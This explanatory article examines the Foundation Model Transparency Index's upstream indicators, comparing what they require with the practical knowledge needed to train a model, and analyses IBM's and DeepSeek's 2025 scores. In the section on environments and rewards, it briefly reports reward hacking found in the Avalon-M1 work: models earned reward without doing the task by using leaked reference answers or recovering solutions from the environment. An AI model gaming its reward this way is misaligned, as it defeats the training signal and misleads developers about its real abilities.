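# What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures about undisclosed training knowledge

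## The index and the knowledge needed to train a model

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a scorecard of how much AI companies tell the public about the models they build. Academic researchers, most of them at Stanford University, have published three editions, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. Each edition has 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. A company gets one point for every indicator on which it has made enough information public, so scores run from 0 to 100. Each score covers only the company's flagship model, which is usually its most capable and most expensive.

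The upstream indicators cover the data, computing power (usually just "compute"), methods and, since 2025, cost that go into building a model. They made up 32 of the 100 indicators in the first two editions and 34 in the third. A low upstream score could mean that a company has a great deal of know-how that outsiders lack, and a high score that it has shared most of its know-how. Whether the scores can be read this way depends on what it takes to build a model and on what the researchers set out to measure.

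### How companies build a foundation model

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that other people adapt for their own uses. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) contrast this approach with the older practice of building a separate model for each task. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4, which powered a tutor at Khan Academy, a fraud detection tool at the payments company Stripe and a language preservation project of the Icelandic government. Building such a model takes immense amounts of data and computation, while adapting a finished one takes far less. A few companies therefore build the best-known models, and thousands of others use them.

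Training a language model begins with collecting text. Companies crawl the web, license archives from publishers, pay people to write examples, reuse conversations from their own products and generate text with other models. Much of this raw text is useless as it stands, so engineers remove menus, spam and repeated passages, filter for quality, and decide how much code, conversation and text in each language to keep.

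The next step is initial training, in which the model starts as a very large set of random numbers, called weights. A program shows it a stretch of text, has it predict the next word or piece of a word, and adjusts the weights to make the right continuation slightly more probable. After trillions of predictions, the model can continue almost any text fluently, but it is not yet much use as an assistant. Making it useful takes post-training, a further round of training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of material. In fine-tuning, the model learns from worked examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces answers, a person or a program grades them, and training makes the highly graded kind more likely.

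Every stage of training involves choices that theory does not settle, such as what mix of data to use, how much to adjust the weights at each step, and when to stop. To make these choices, teams train small models with different settings, compare the results, and use the best settings for the large run. The final training run is the computation that produces the released model, excluding all earlier experiments.

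The final training run can be a small part of the cost of developing a model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports IBM's estimate that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for the search for good training settings, $2 million for the final run of initial training, and $2 million for post-training and its experiments. Writer, a company that sells language models to businesses, gave a total of $7 million to $8 million, with about $6 million for compute and $1.5 million for research and development. Wan and colleagues interpret this as four fifths for the final run, compared with one fifth at IBM, but Writer's breakdown doesn't specify how much of the compute was used for trial runs. No other company in the 2025 edition disclosed a cost, so it is unclear which split is typical.

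### Who runs the index, and what for

Stanford computer scientists Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang brought together colleagues from Stanford, MIT and Princeton to design the index, according to *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the launch announcement from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The lead author of the 2025 edition is at Berkeley. An outside board of five, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, advises on the index's design and presentation.

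Bommasani and colleagues started from the complaint that the field was becoming less transparent. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI had declined to give details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method. The researchers considered transparency a precondition of public accountability, scientific innovation and effective governance, and hoped the index would increase it in two ways. Public comparison would put pressure on companies and give their responsible-AI teams a concrete list to argue from. Legislators could use the same list to choose and define disclosure requirements. According to the launch announcement, transparency also matters to businesses that need to know whether they can safely build on a model, academics who study one, and consumers who want redress for harm.

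None of these aims is to estimate how much one company knows about training that another does not. The closest is promoting competition, which Wan and colleagues list among the reasons for transparency. Bommasani told Stanford HAI that the researchers intended most indicators to be "not in contention with competitive interests". If they succeeded, the index leaves out much of what a rival would most like to learn.

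Points also don't measure how good a company's practices are. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that discloses paying its data workers one cent an hour, which would earn the point on wages, while a company that pays $20 an hour without disclosing it would not. Similarly, a laboratory that keeps its method secret gets zero whether the method is brilliant or mediocre.

The headline results of the three editions are these:

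| Edition | Companies scored | Mean score | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) | 12 (Amazon) |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 (BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow, scored as one developer) | 33 (Adept) |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 (IBM) | 14 (Midjourney and xAI) |

The 2025 mean is also reported as 40 in the paper's abstract and as 41 on the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

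In 2023 the researchers searched company websites and the wider web and scored what they found. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the same 100 indicators but asked the companies to report on them. They approached 19 developers, and 14 submitted reports, which disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators per developer. For 2025 the researchers rewrote most of the indicators and approached 23 companies, but only seven prepared reports. The researchers compiled reports from public sources for six more, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Because the indicators, the companies and the sources of information all changed, the drop in the average score from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025 is a poor measure of how much less companies now disclose.

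Companies scored lowest on the upstream indicators in all three editions of the index. In 2023, three of the ten developers scored zero on them. In 2024, developers earned an average of 46% of the available upstream points, compared with more than 60% in the rest of the index. In 2025, the average was 9.2 out of 34 points. IBM scored 34, while Midjourney and Mistral scored zero.

### Four kinds of training information

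Practical training knowledge here means what a competent team would need to know to build a model of similar quality at similar cost. The team already has good engineers, chips and money, so general skill does not count. The definition includes cost because a team with an unlimited budget could rediscover most settings by trial and error. IBM spent $2 million searching for good settings, and a team that already had the results could have skipped much of that search.

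Companies publish such knowledge in very different forms, and a single step of data processing is enough to show them. Web crawls pick up the same text again and again: a press release on forty news sites, or a software licence in thousands of code repositories. Repeated text wastes compute and makes the model more likely to recite it word for word, so engineers look for near-copies. A common method is to cut each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words and compare the sets of runs. If A and B are the sets from two documents, their similarity is

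J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two together. Two documents with 90 distinct runs each, 80 of them in common, have 100 between them and a similarity of 0.8. The engineer picks a threshold and deletes one of any pair that reaches it. A billion documents make about 500 million billion pairs, too many to compare one by one, so teams usually estimate the similarity from short numerical fingerprints, a technique known as MinHash.

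A company could publish any of the following about this step (the details are invented):

- A fact, meaning a number or a name: duplicates made up 38% of the documents, or the company used MinHash.
- A description, meaning an account of what the company did: it removed near-copies within each monthly crawl, before filtering for quality, and kept the newest version.
- A procedure, meaning instructions precise enough to follow: the length of the runs, the number of fingerprints per document, the threshold, the rule for choosing which copy survives, and the place of this step among the others.
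- An artefact, meaning the thing itself: the program that removes the duplicates, or the cleaned text.

These kinds of disclosure differ in how useful they are to a rival. Learning only that a company removes duplicates is almost useless, because every competent laboratory does so. A description of the method may help the rival avoid a mistake, and the procedure can save it a round of experiments. An artefact saves the most labour but can leave the reasoning obscure. A team that receives the cleaned text can train on it immediately and still not know how to clean next year's crawl. Similarly, a program with the threshold set at 0.8 contains no record of what went wrong at 0.7.

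Each indicator is scored one or zero, so the score cannot reflect these differences. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that companies that meet an indicator's threshold get the same point even if some share far less than others, and that companies that fall just short get the same zero as those that disclose nothing. Splitting a topic into several indicators helps somewhat. The 2025 edition has separate indicators for which processing methods a company uses, why it uses them and how it carries them out, so a fuller account of the same step can earn more points.

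### Disclosure, open weights and rebuilding a model

People often use "open" to describe three separate acts: publishing information about a model, releasing its weights, and enabling someone else to rebuild it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a statement by the index's researchers, reserves "open" for models whose weights anyone can download and "transparent" for companies that disclose significant information about their practices.

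In the 2025 index, some developers that release their model weights scored far below one that does not. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba release theirs and scored 31, 32 and 26, while Writer does not and scored 72, the second-highest result. Open developers score higher on average, and most of their lead comes from the upstream indicators. Releasing the weights earns one point out of 100, and that point is not among the upstream indicators.

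An outsider who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, study its structure and fine-tune it for new purposes. Many users therefore don't need to know how the developer trained it. But training takes a great deal of practical knowledge, and little of it can be recovered from the weights. Nobody can read off them the list of training documents, the order of the training stages, or the settings that the developer tried and dropped.

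Rebuilding a model requires much more: the data or an exact recipe for it, the code, the settings, and the compute to run it all. In the 2025 edition, only IBM comes close to disclosing enough. According to Stanford HAI, it is the only company that gave outside researchers enough detail to replicate its training data and gave external parties, such as auditors, access to that data. Wan and colleagues add that no other company released code that lets third parties train and run its flagship model. These findings reflect the researchers' judgement of IBM's answers and don't show that anyone has rebuilt Granite from what IBM disclosed.

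Even complete training instructions explain how to build only one particular model. IBM put the cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite model at $10 million, while Bommasani and colleagues put the cost of the most capable systems of 2023, including GPT-4, at hundreds of millions. A team that followed IBM's instructions exactly would end up with a small model for business use. The team might still lack most of what it needs to build a frontier model, and IBM's 95 points on the index don't measure that gap.

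A company's score on data, compute and methods does not by itself show how much practical training knowledge is missing from public view. A zero may mean that the company withheld a valuable method, or one that every serious laboratory already uses. It may also mean that the company never had the answer to hand, as some developers told Bommasani and colleagues in 2024. A company can earn a point for disclosing a working procedure, or for disclosing its water consumption, which is of public interest but does not help anyone train a model. Distinguishing these cases requires reading the wording of the indicators and the answers that companies gave.

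## What the data, compute and methods indicators ask

Each indicator consists of a name, a one-line question, notes and a sample answer. The notes set the threshold for earning the point, which is often lower than the question suggests. IBM's report for the 2025 edition includes the full text of all 100 indicators, along with the company's answers and the scorers' reasons.

The 34 upstream indicators form six groups: data acquisition (12 indicators), data processing (3), data properties (5), compute (9), methods (3) and other resources (2). More than half concern data.

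### Where the data came from

One of the data acquisition indicators asks which methods a company uses to obtain data. The notes list existing public datasets, web crawling, data from the company's own products, licensing, new data made by people, text generated by models, and anything else. The other eleven indicators ask about particular methods:

- Public datasets: the five largest sources by volume.
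- Web crawling: the name of the crawler, and how website owners can opt out.
- Usage data, which comes from people using the company's products: the five largest sources, and how the company tells those users.
- Licensed data: the five largest sources, and how the company pays for them.
- New data made by people: the five largest sources, the instructions to the workers, and the workers' pay, location and protections.
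- Synthetic data, which models generate: the five largest sources, and the main purpose of each.

The limit of five sources is new. Wan and colleagues explain that companies had disclosed nothing on some topics in earlier editions, so the researchers talked with companies and decided to ask only about the largest contributions. The limit leaves out little when one source can be as large as Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages. But naming such a broad source gives little detail about the text a company used. The sample answer for public datasets names only Common Crawl and the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. Two companies could both give that answer and, after filtering, train on very different text.

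Many of these questions serve people with a stake in the data, such as website owners, users and data workers, and the answers don't help anyone train a model. The labour indicator requires companies to disclose data workers' pay in dollars or local currency, list every country where at least a quarter of the workers are located, and describe their protections. For licensed data, a company can either describe how it pays or state that its contract forbids disclosing this.

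A rival would learn more from the instructions to data workers, which it could give to its own workers. It would also want to know how the company made its synthetic data, but the indicators cover only the name of the generating model and the data's main purpose. In the sample answer, one model writes examples for fine-tuning and another writes candidate responses for people to choose between. The company doesn't have to publish its prompts, the number of examples or the rules for discarding bad ones.

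### What the company did to the data, and what the data contained

The three data processing indicators require a company to disclose all the methods that substantively change the content of the data, the main purpose of each method, and how the company implements it. The sample answers for the third indicator include "an in-house regular expression", which is a search pattern, and "an in-house tool based on n-gram overlap", which compares short runs of words. A company that removes near-copies could therefore earn the point without giving the length of the runs or the similarity at which it deletes a document, and another team would still have to find both by experiment.

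A company need only report the size of each type of data to one significant figure, such as 4 trillion tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). It must list every language that makes up at least 1% of the text, give each language's share to two significant figures, and briefly explain how it identified languages. The indicator on domains requires the shares of the main subjects or kinds of source, such as news and code, to one significant figure.

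These shares can describe the data a company collected, before it decided how much of each part to use in training. IBM earned both points with percentages that it calculated "before tokenization or any further subsampling for data mixtures". By this count, finance and business made up 40% of its data, and code made up 7%. IBM also based the percentages on the number of documents, so a short web page counts as much as a long report. A reader can't tell from them what share of the training text was code.

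The indicator on external data access requires the company to name at least one financially independent party with direct access to the data. That party may be an auditor, so a company can meet the requirement without making any of the data public.

Data replicability has two conditions:

1. The company lists the public datasets it trained on and says where to find them.
2. It does the same for any training data that outsiders can get from third parties.

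The researchers took these two conditions from the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Neither applies to data that the company made itself. When the scorers gave IBM the point, they wrote that for internally developed datasets "nothing is required for this indicator". Stanford HAI's finding that outsiders could replicate IBM's training data is based on this indicator. IBM also published a recipe for filtering web text, which neither condition requires. But another company could meet both conditions with a model trained mostly on its own synthetic data, which nobody outside the company could assemble.

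### Compute, methods and other resources

The nine compute indicators cover:

- the number of operations in the final training run, and the total including experiments;
- the duration, in calendar time and in hardware hours;
- the number and type of chips, and who provided them;
- the energy, carbon emissions and water;
- how the company divided its compute among teams.

A company must give its compute to one significant figure and describe how it measured or estimated the number. How precise this is depends on the number reported. If a company reports 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the real figure is between 4.5 and 5.5 × 10²⁵, within about 10% of the reported one, but if it reports 1 × 10²⁵, the real figure is between 0.95 and 1.5 × 10²⁵ and could be up to 50% higher than reported.

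Several of these indicators can rest on a single measurement. IBM started from 832,102 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour, and multiplied:

compute = 832,102 × 6.8 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 5.66 × 10²³ operations

energy = 832,102 × 0.7 kW × 1.3 ≈ 757 MWh

carbon = 757,000 kWh × 0.39 kg ≈ 295 tonnes

water = 757,000 kWh × 2.83 litres ≈ 2.1 million litres

The factor of 1.3 allows for cooling and other overheads in the data centre. A rival who knows the GPU-hours therefore learns nothing more about training from the environmental figures.

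An outsider could have come close to the compute figure even without the GPU-hours. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (model weight) per token. With IBM's stated 8 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens, this gives 5.8 × 10²³ operations, within 2% of IBM's figure (calculation made for this reference). Total compute including experiments is harder to estimate from outside, because it depends on how much the company tried and discarded.

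Under methods, a company must describe all the stages of building the model, and the aim of each stage or the change it made. The notes call for a "clear and complete description" of the stages, but the sample answer just lists five names, including "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The sample objective for initial training is to predict the next token, which nearly every language model is trained to do.

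To meet the remaining methods indicator, a company must provide code that lets third parties train and run the model, but this code "does not need to match the code used internally". For the indicator on evaluating capabilities, companies can also publish code that differs from their own, but it must reproduce their reported results. The requirements are therefore stricter for rerunning a model's tests than for rerunning its training.

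The resource indicators also cover the company's organisation chart and the cost of the model. The chart must show headcounts or each team's share of the staff. A cost estimate to one significant figure is enough if the company explains it. The sample answer divides $200 million among data, staff and compute, but the notes don't require a breakdown.

### Questions about the model that bear on building it

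Some of what a builder would want to know falls outside the upstream group. Five of the model indicators are relevant:

- Basic model properties: the types of input and output, the model's size, its components and its architecture, meaning how its parts fit together. A company must disclose all of these for one point.
- Deeper model properties: the architecture in enough detail for an outsider to implement it in full.
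- Model dependencies: any models from which this one derives, and the method, such as fine-tuning or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).
- Capabilities taxonomy: the capabilities that the company worked on in post-training.
- Train-test overlap: how much of each capability test also appears in the training data, and how the company measured this.

The indicator on deeper properties has the most demanding technical threshold of these. A configuration file meets it if the file specifies the whole architecture, including the number and width of the layers. Companies that release weights normally have to publish this information because nobody can run the weights without it.

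Dependencies matter for judging cost because, if a company distilled its model from a stronger one, a rival without access to the stronger model can't expect the same result for the same money. Train-test overlap matters for judging the whole recipe, since a model may score well on questions it has already seen. In 2025, Wan and colleagues gave seven companies the point for dependencies, seven for post-training capabilities, five for deeper properties and none for train-test overlap.

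### Mostly facts, few procedures

The table sorts the indicators by the least information that earns the point.

**Indicators by kind of information (sorting made for this reference)**

| Kind | Upstream indicators | Upstream count | Related model indicators | Model count |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Fact | Acquisition methods; public datasets; crawling; usage data; licensed data sources; human-made data sources; labour practices; synthetic data sources; data size; languages; domains; external access; replicability; all nine compute indicators; organisation chart; cost | 24 | Basic properties; dependencies; post-training capabilities; train-test overlap | 4 |
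| Description | Notice to users; payment for licensed data; purpose of synthetic data; processing methods, purposes and techniques; model stages; model objectives | 8 | None | 0 |
| Procedure | Instructions for data generation | 1 | Deeper properties | 1 |
| Artefact | Code access | 1 | None | 0 |
| Total | | 34 | | 5 |

Some of these placements are debatable. External data access counts as a fact because the public receives only a name, although the third party receives the data. Replicability counts as a fact because the company has to supply lists of names and places. Processing techniques arguably belong under procedure, since many companies would answer in more detail than the threshold requires. Moving replicability and processing techniques to procedure, and external data access to artefact, would still leave 22 of the 34 upstream indicators as facts.

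The only procedure that the upstream indicators require companies to disclose is the set of instructions given to people who write or label data. No upstream indicator requires equally precise instructions for the training itself, and the only artefact required can be code that the company never used.

### How the 2025 edition changed the thresholds

The researchers wanted the 2025 edition to be stricter where earlier points had rewarded useless answers. They give the example of describing a language model as capable of "text generation". The old and new thresholds for the question on capabilities read:

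| 2023 and 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|
| "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of the multiple capabilities" | "a list of capabilities specifically optimized for in the post-training phase" |

Under the old wording, a company could describe what its finished model did. Now it has to disclose what its engineers tried to improve during training. The answer can still be as short as the sample, which lists coding, factual retrieval, languages other than English, and tool use.

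The compute questions became more precise too. In the original notes, Bommasani and colleagues accepted a single compute figure that either included or excluded experiments, as long as the company said which. The 2025 edition has a separate indicator for each. It also requires training duration in hardware hours, not just calendar time.

Other thresholds became easier to meet. The earlier editions required companies to disclose the sources of all their training data, while the 2025 edition requires only the five largest of each type. The earlier editions also had an indicator for direct access to the data without the company acting as gatekeeper, but now access for one named third party is enough. Another old indicator covered how a company chose which datasets, or parts of datasets, to include. Scorers accepted incomplete answers, but this indicator came closer than most to covering the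 reasoning behind a training mixture. The 2025 edition has no separate indicator for it.

### What no indicator requires

Asked how it divided its compute, IBM reported using 37% for work on the data mixture and 17% for tuning hyperparameters, the settings a team chooses before a run. Initial training and post-training took 16% each. IBM therefore used more than half of its compute to find a good mixture and good settings. It earned its point for publishing these percentages, and no indicator requires a company to publish the mixture or settings it found.

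The 100 indicators also have no requirement to disclose:

- how the mixture changes during training;
- the environments and rewards for reinforcement learning;
- the results of failed experiments;
- the handling of hardware faults and unstable runs.

A company might reveal some of these in its code or technical report, but no point depends on it.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, shows what such information looks like. It covers six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters, and comes with their training data, logs and code. The index doesn't score universities, so the release has no score to compare with IBM's.

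The K2 Team trained its largest model on 7.05 trillion tokens with one data mixture, then on 8.05 trillion with another. The second had more web text, and it gave less weight to source code and more to examples of reasoning about code. When the team switched mixtures, it reset the learning rate, which controls how much each training step adjusts the model's weights, and raised it again over 1,000 steps. The team chose its mixture by predicting test scores at full scale instead of relying on scores from small trials. A company could earn the index's point on domains without disclosing any of this.

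The timing of data can matter even when the total amount stays the same. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes an experiment that added a small amount of general training data, 0.5% on average, to reinforcement learning on four different schedules. Stopping the general data halfway gave better final results in coding and on a science test than keeping its share constant, but the model kept less of its improvement at predicting general text. Results in mathematics were similar on all four schedules. This narrow experiment covered one stage of training, so it doesn't show how much schedules matter in initial training.

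**Hyperparameters.** *K2-Horizon* lists the learning rate, batch size, number of steps and other settings for each model, and describes the trials behind them. In one set of trials, the best learning rate η fell roughly with the square root of the number of active parameters N, those that the model uses for each token:

η ∝ 1 / √N

A model four times as large would thus need half the learning rate. The rule implies that the team's 32-billion model needed a learning rate lower than that of its 3.7-billion model by a factor of 2.9, and the team used a factor of 2.7 (calculation made for this reference).

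The batch size is how much text a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. The team planned to use about 67 million tokens for its largest model, then tested scaled-down versions on three small models. Halving the batch reduced the models' training error by 2.7% to 5.1%. On text outside the training data, the gain was at most 1.1%, and one model did slightly worse. The team chose the halved batch of 34 million tokens. A rival who knew only this number would save some trials but wouldn't know how weak the evidence for it was.

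**Environments and rewards.** In reinforcement learning for agents, a model works on tasks in an environment, such as a simulated computer or a search engine, and a program called a verifier scores the result. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained separate versions for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while abstaining where appropriate, then merged their weights into one model. A company can earn the index's points on stages, objectives and capabilities by naming reinforcement learning, stating its general aim, and listing the skills it worked on, without disclosing any tasks or scoring rules.

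Good tasks and scoring rules are hard to make. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model in 147 environments. They found several forms of reward hacking, in which a model collects reward without doing the intended task. For instance, reference answers leaked to the model, or it could recover solutions from the environment. A team that copied the list of environments without fixing these flaws might train its model to exploit them.

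The same work suggests how much post-training can add. Zarov and colleagues started from the open base model behind Nemotron 3 Super and post-trained it separately. Their model beat Nemotron on every test when each ran in its best tested configuration. For their model, that configuration could be a group of agents working together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the environments and rewards. It does show that two teams can start from the same weights and end with models of different quality.

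**Failed experiments.** The index covers how much compute a company used on experiments, but not what it learned from them. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), another technical report, describes a trial run in which the training error suddenly jumped. The team first suspected that the learning rate was too high. It reproduced the problem in a model with fewer layers, which let it test remedies with much less compute. It then trained the full model stably at the learning rate it had originally predicted. Knowing this could keep another team from lowering its learning rate unnecessarily.

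The K2 Team had similar setbacks in post-training. When it applied its mathematics training to a late version of its smallest model, the outputs lost their variety, so the team alternated between mathematics and coding instead. Long tasks made its small models prone to repeating themselves, so the team added a short extra training stage to correct this. A list of the final stages would include these remedies but might not explain the reasons for them.

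**Faults and unstable runs.** Chips and jobs fail regularly on a large cluster. The K2 Team saved a copy of its model about every 250 steps, and training restarted automatically after faults. A separate program checked the training error every 30 minutes. If the error stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeded 1.2 in at least one of them, the program restarted the run from a copy saved before the jump. These thresholds suit the error levels of this run, so another team would have to set its own.

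Restarting from the latest copy didn't always work. The team went back to an earlier copy 40 times during the initial training of its largest model, once by 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens (calculation made for this reference). Near step 200,500, the run restarted more than 40 times from the same copy, and it got past the trouble only after the team returned to step 200,000. These details are useful to anyone running a large cluster, but a company can earn all nine compute points without disclosing any of them.

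For training in 2026, the most valuable missing information is probably how to make data and design reinforcement learning tasks. *K2-Horizon* describes data pipelines, the programs and steps that produce training data, as the part of development that open releases most rarely disclose. The team's own pipelines produced about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data for initial training, so the names of a few public datasets would explain little about how to build its models. Tasks and rewards matter for a similar reason, because a team has to make and correct them before it can train on them. Hyperparameters are easier to recover, because teams can start from published rules and test them on small models. Knowing how to handle faults mainly saves time and compute. This order is a judgement, since none of these reports measures how much each kind of information would save a rival.

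## What earns a point: the IBM and DeepSeek reports compared

IBM scored 95 in the 2025 edition and earned all 34 upstream points, while DeepSeek scored 32 and earned 11 upstream points. Yet DeepSeek published a detailed account of how it trained a model to reason through hard problems, and IBM's report contains nothing comparable. Much of the gap in scores reflects how much each company disclosed, and the rest comes from the rules for awarding points and the choice of questions.

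### Which answers earn a point

A developer usually earns a point by giving the information. In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues required the developer to state it in its own documentation or point to it explicitly, so a vague answer scored zero. They scored each indicator zero or one because a narrow criterion leaves less room for the scorers' opinions. Two researchers score every answer separately and settle their differences by discussion. Wan and colleagues report that the researchers disagreed on 138 of 1,300 scores in 2025.

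A company can also earn a point by stating clearly that it doesn't do the thing in question. In 2023, for instance, a developer that gave users no way to send feedback could generally earn the feedback point by disclosing that. The rule suits an index that measures disclosure rather than conduct. Bommasani and colleagues reasoned similarly about developers that release their weights and can't easily track how people use the model. They wrote that such a developer can be fully transparent by being clear about what it does and does not monitor.

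These answers were very rare in 2023, but they noticeably affected scores a year later, when companies wrote their own reports. The average score on data labour rose from 17% to 50%. Bommasani and colleagues attribute much of the rise to Microsoft, Mistral, and the BigCode group, which used no workers outside their own organisations. The other 11 developers averaged 36%. Of the companies that disclosed using outside workers, only Stability AI also disclosed their wages. The higher average therefore came with little new information about how companies pay for and organise data labour.

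The 2025 edition added two more ways to earn a point. A company can name a contract that forbids the disclosure or, on some indicators, explain that another party holds the information. Wan and colleagues say they added both because earlier editions had asked for facts that a developer could get only from someone else. A developer that rents its chips, for example, needs figures from the cloud provider to report its energy use. After talking with companies, the researchers decided to give the point to a developer that states what it lacks and names the party it depends on.

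This reasoning is more convincing for missing figures than for contracts, because a company that signs a confidentiality clause has agreed to the secrecy and might have negotiated other terms. The allowance is also broad enough that a company earns the point on data workers' pay, location and protections if it discloses that it doesn't know them. It doesn't cover trade secrets, so a company that withholds a figure to protect its competitive position gets a zero.

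Whether "we do not do this" earns a point depends on the notes to each indicator, as three answers in IBM's report show:

- IBM had not measured how far its training data overlapped with its capability tests. It got a zero.
- IBM had not measured the model's risks before safety training, because the untuned model can't follow instructions and so doesn't suit the tests. It got the point for disclosing how well its safety measures work.
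- IBM gave the same explanation, word for word, on the next indicator, which covers code and prompts for reproducing that evaluation. It got a zero, because only a company that does nothing at all to reduce risk is exempt there.

### What IBM's upstream points rest on

**Upstream points by kind of answer (count made for this reference)**

| Kind of answer | IBM | DeepSeek |
|---|---:|---:|
| The information itself | 28 | 11 |
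| "We do not do this" | 5 | 0 |
| Part of the information, plus a contract that forbids the rest | 1 | 0 |
| Another party holds the information | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 34 | 11 |

Without the six points in the middle rows, IBM would still lead DeepSeek 28 to 11. The special rules account for about a quarter of the gap.

Two of the five "we do not do this" points concern data from IBM's own products. IBM sells to businesses and does not train on their prompts, so it had no sources to name and no users to notify. The other three concern the sources of new data made by people, the instructions given to the workers who make it, and those workers' pay and conditions. IBM answered that it had acquired no such data, so it earned the point for instructions without publishing any.

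Rivals can still learn from a true "none". They learn that IBM built its model without a large base of users or a workforce of annotators, both of which a newcomer would struggle to get. IBM instead generated examples with five models that anyone can download: two Mixtral models from the French company Mistral, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, and two of IBM's own code models. Knowing this may be more useful to a team planning its budget than a list of annotation contractors.

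IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* complicates the "none" on human-made data, because it describes work with two outside firms. DataForce collected additional safety data, and Defined.ai supplied varied examples as a starting point for generating synthetic data. IBM used some of the human-made data to train adapters, small add-ons that tailor a finished model to a particular task. IBM Research doesn't specify which model the safety data went into, so the two accounts may both be right.

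The way data is categorized also affects what a company has to disclose. IBM lists Scale among the companies it licenses data from, while the index's notes give Scale AI as an example of a source of new human-made data. A company that licenses a dataset people have already written doesn't have to disclose the instructions those people followed.

The indicator on model dependencies, which is outside the upstream group, has a similar problem. IBM earned that point by stating that Granite does not derive from any other model, but it trained Granite partly on the outputs of Mixtral and Phi, which is distillation in the broad sense. A rival would learn more from IBM's answer about synthetic data than from the one about dependencies.

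IBM named four suppliers of licensed data. It said that it pays three of them a licence fee, without giving amounts, and that its contract with the fourth, Webhose, forbids disclosure. The scorers gave IBM the point for payment.

**Replicability.** IBM refers to nine pages of its technical report that list its datasets and link to the public ones. Some datasets that IBM curated itself have no link because they aren't public, so a team following the list would have to find substitutes. One of the five "public datasets" that IBM names elsewhere is also its own web crawl.

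IBM earned the point for outside access by naming Schellman, a firm that examined the data as part of an audit for an AI management certificate, but a model builder learns nothing from this disclosure.

IBM's account of data processing is far more useful. The threshold would have allowed it to name an in-house tool for each step, but it gave details that another team could apply:

1. Extract the text from web pages and PDF files with two named open-source tools.
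2. Remove exact copies by comparing a digital fingerprint of each document.
3. Find near-copies with MinHash, confirm them by the overlap of their word runs, and keep one of each pair.
4. Discard a document if more than 90% of its lines are bullet points, more than 30% end in an ellipsis, or symbols exceed 10% of the number of words.
5. Score the remaining text with a small language model trained on documents of known high quality.

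IBM's answer doesn't give the similarity threshold for near-copies. But IBM has released the software, called Data Prep Kit, and the recipe for GneissWeb, its filtered web dataset of 10 trillion tokens. According to IBM Research, its engineers started with 10 petabytes of raw text, code and web files and first reduced them to 700 terabytes. IBM has also released DiGiT, a set of tools for generating synthetic training data, which in two cases cut the time to fine-tune Granite from three months to three weeks. This software would save another team a lot of work, but IBM would have earned the same 34 points without releasing either tool.

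### What IBM's compute figures tell a builder

IBM's figure for the final run, 5.66 × 10²³ operations, is within 2% of the estimate from the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. This agreement may not be an independent check, because IBM based its figure on a measured speed of 6.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per GPU-hour. Training software often calculates this speed from the number of parameters and tokens, which the rule of thumb also uses.

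The duration is harder to reconcile. IBM reported 768 chips and a training period of 120 days, but that many chips running continuously would complete 832,102 GPU-hours in 45 days (calculation made for this reference). The run may have had long pauses or used fewer chips at times. IBM did not explain the difference, and the scorers awarded the points for duration and hardware without comment. A team that planned its schedule around the 120 days could be wrong by a factor of more than two.

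For the whole Granite 3.0 family, including experiments, IBM reported 5.30 × 10²⁴ operations. The ratio to the final run of the 8-billion model is

5.30 × 10²⁴ / 5.66 × 10²³ ≈ 9.4

This ratio overstates the overhead because the larger figure also covers the final runs of the other models in the family. IBM's breakdown by activity allows a better estimate. Initial training took 16% of the compute, so if the breakdown covers the same total, IBM used about six GPU-hours in total for every GPU-hour in the final runs of initial training.

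The breakdown also suggests how much compute IBM's unpublished results could save another team. A team that had the winning mixture and settings could avoid much of the 54% of compute that IBM used to find them, and might build the same models with about half the total.

IBM's cost estimate is the same breakdown in dollars. The model family's 7.7 million GPU-hours come to $17.3 million at IBM's assumed market price of $2.25 per hour. The 8-billion-parameter model accounts for 67.5% of the initial training hours, and IBM says it allocated shared work to this model in proportion to those hours.

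**IBM's cost estimate rebuilt from its compute figures (calculation made for this reference)**

| Activity | Share of compute | Cost for the family | 67.5% of that cost | IBM's stated cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Data mixture | 37% | $6.4 million | $4.3 million | $4 million ("data processing") |
| Hyperparameters | 17% | $2.9 million | $2.0 million | $2 million |
| Initial training | 16% | $2.8 million | $1.9 million | $2 million |
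| Post-training | 16% | $2.8 million | $1.9 million | $2 million |
| Miscellaneous | 14% | $2.4 million | $1.6 million | Not listed |

The match suggests that most of the "data processing" cost was for experiments on the mixture rather than for cleaning text, and that the $10 million covers only chip time. Salaries and licence fees would be extra, so the figure would be a minimum for a newcomer.

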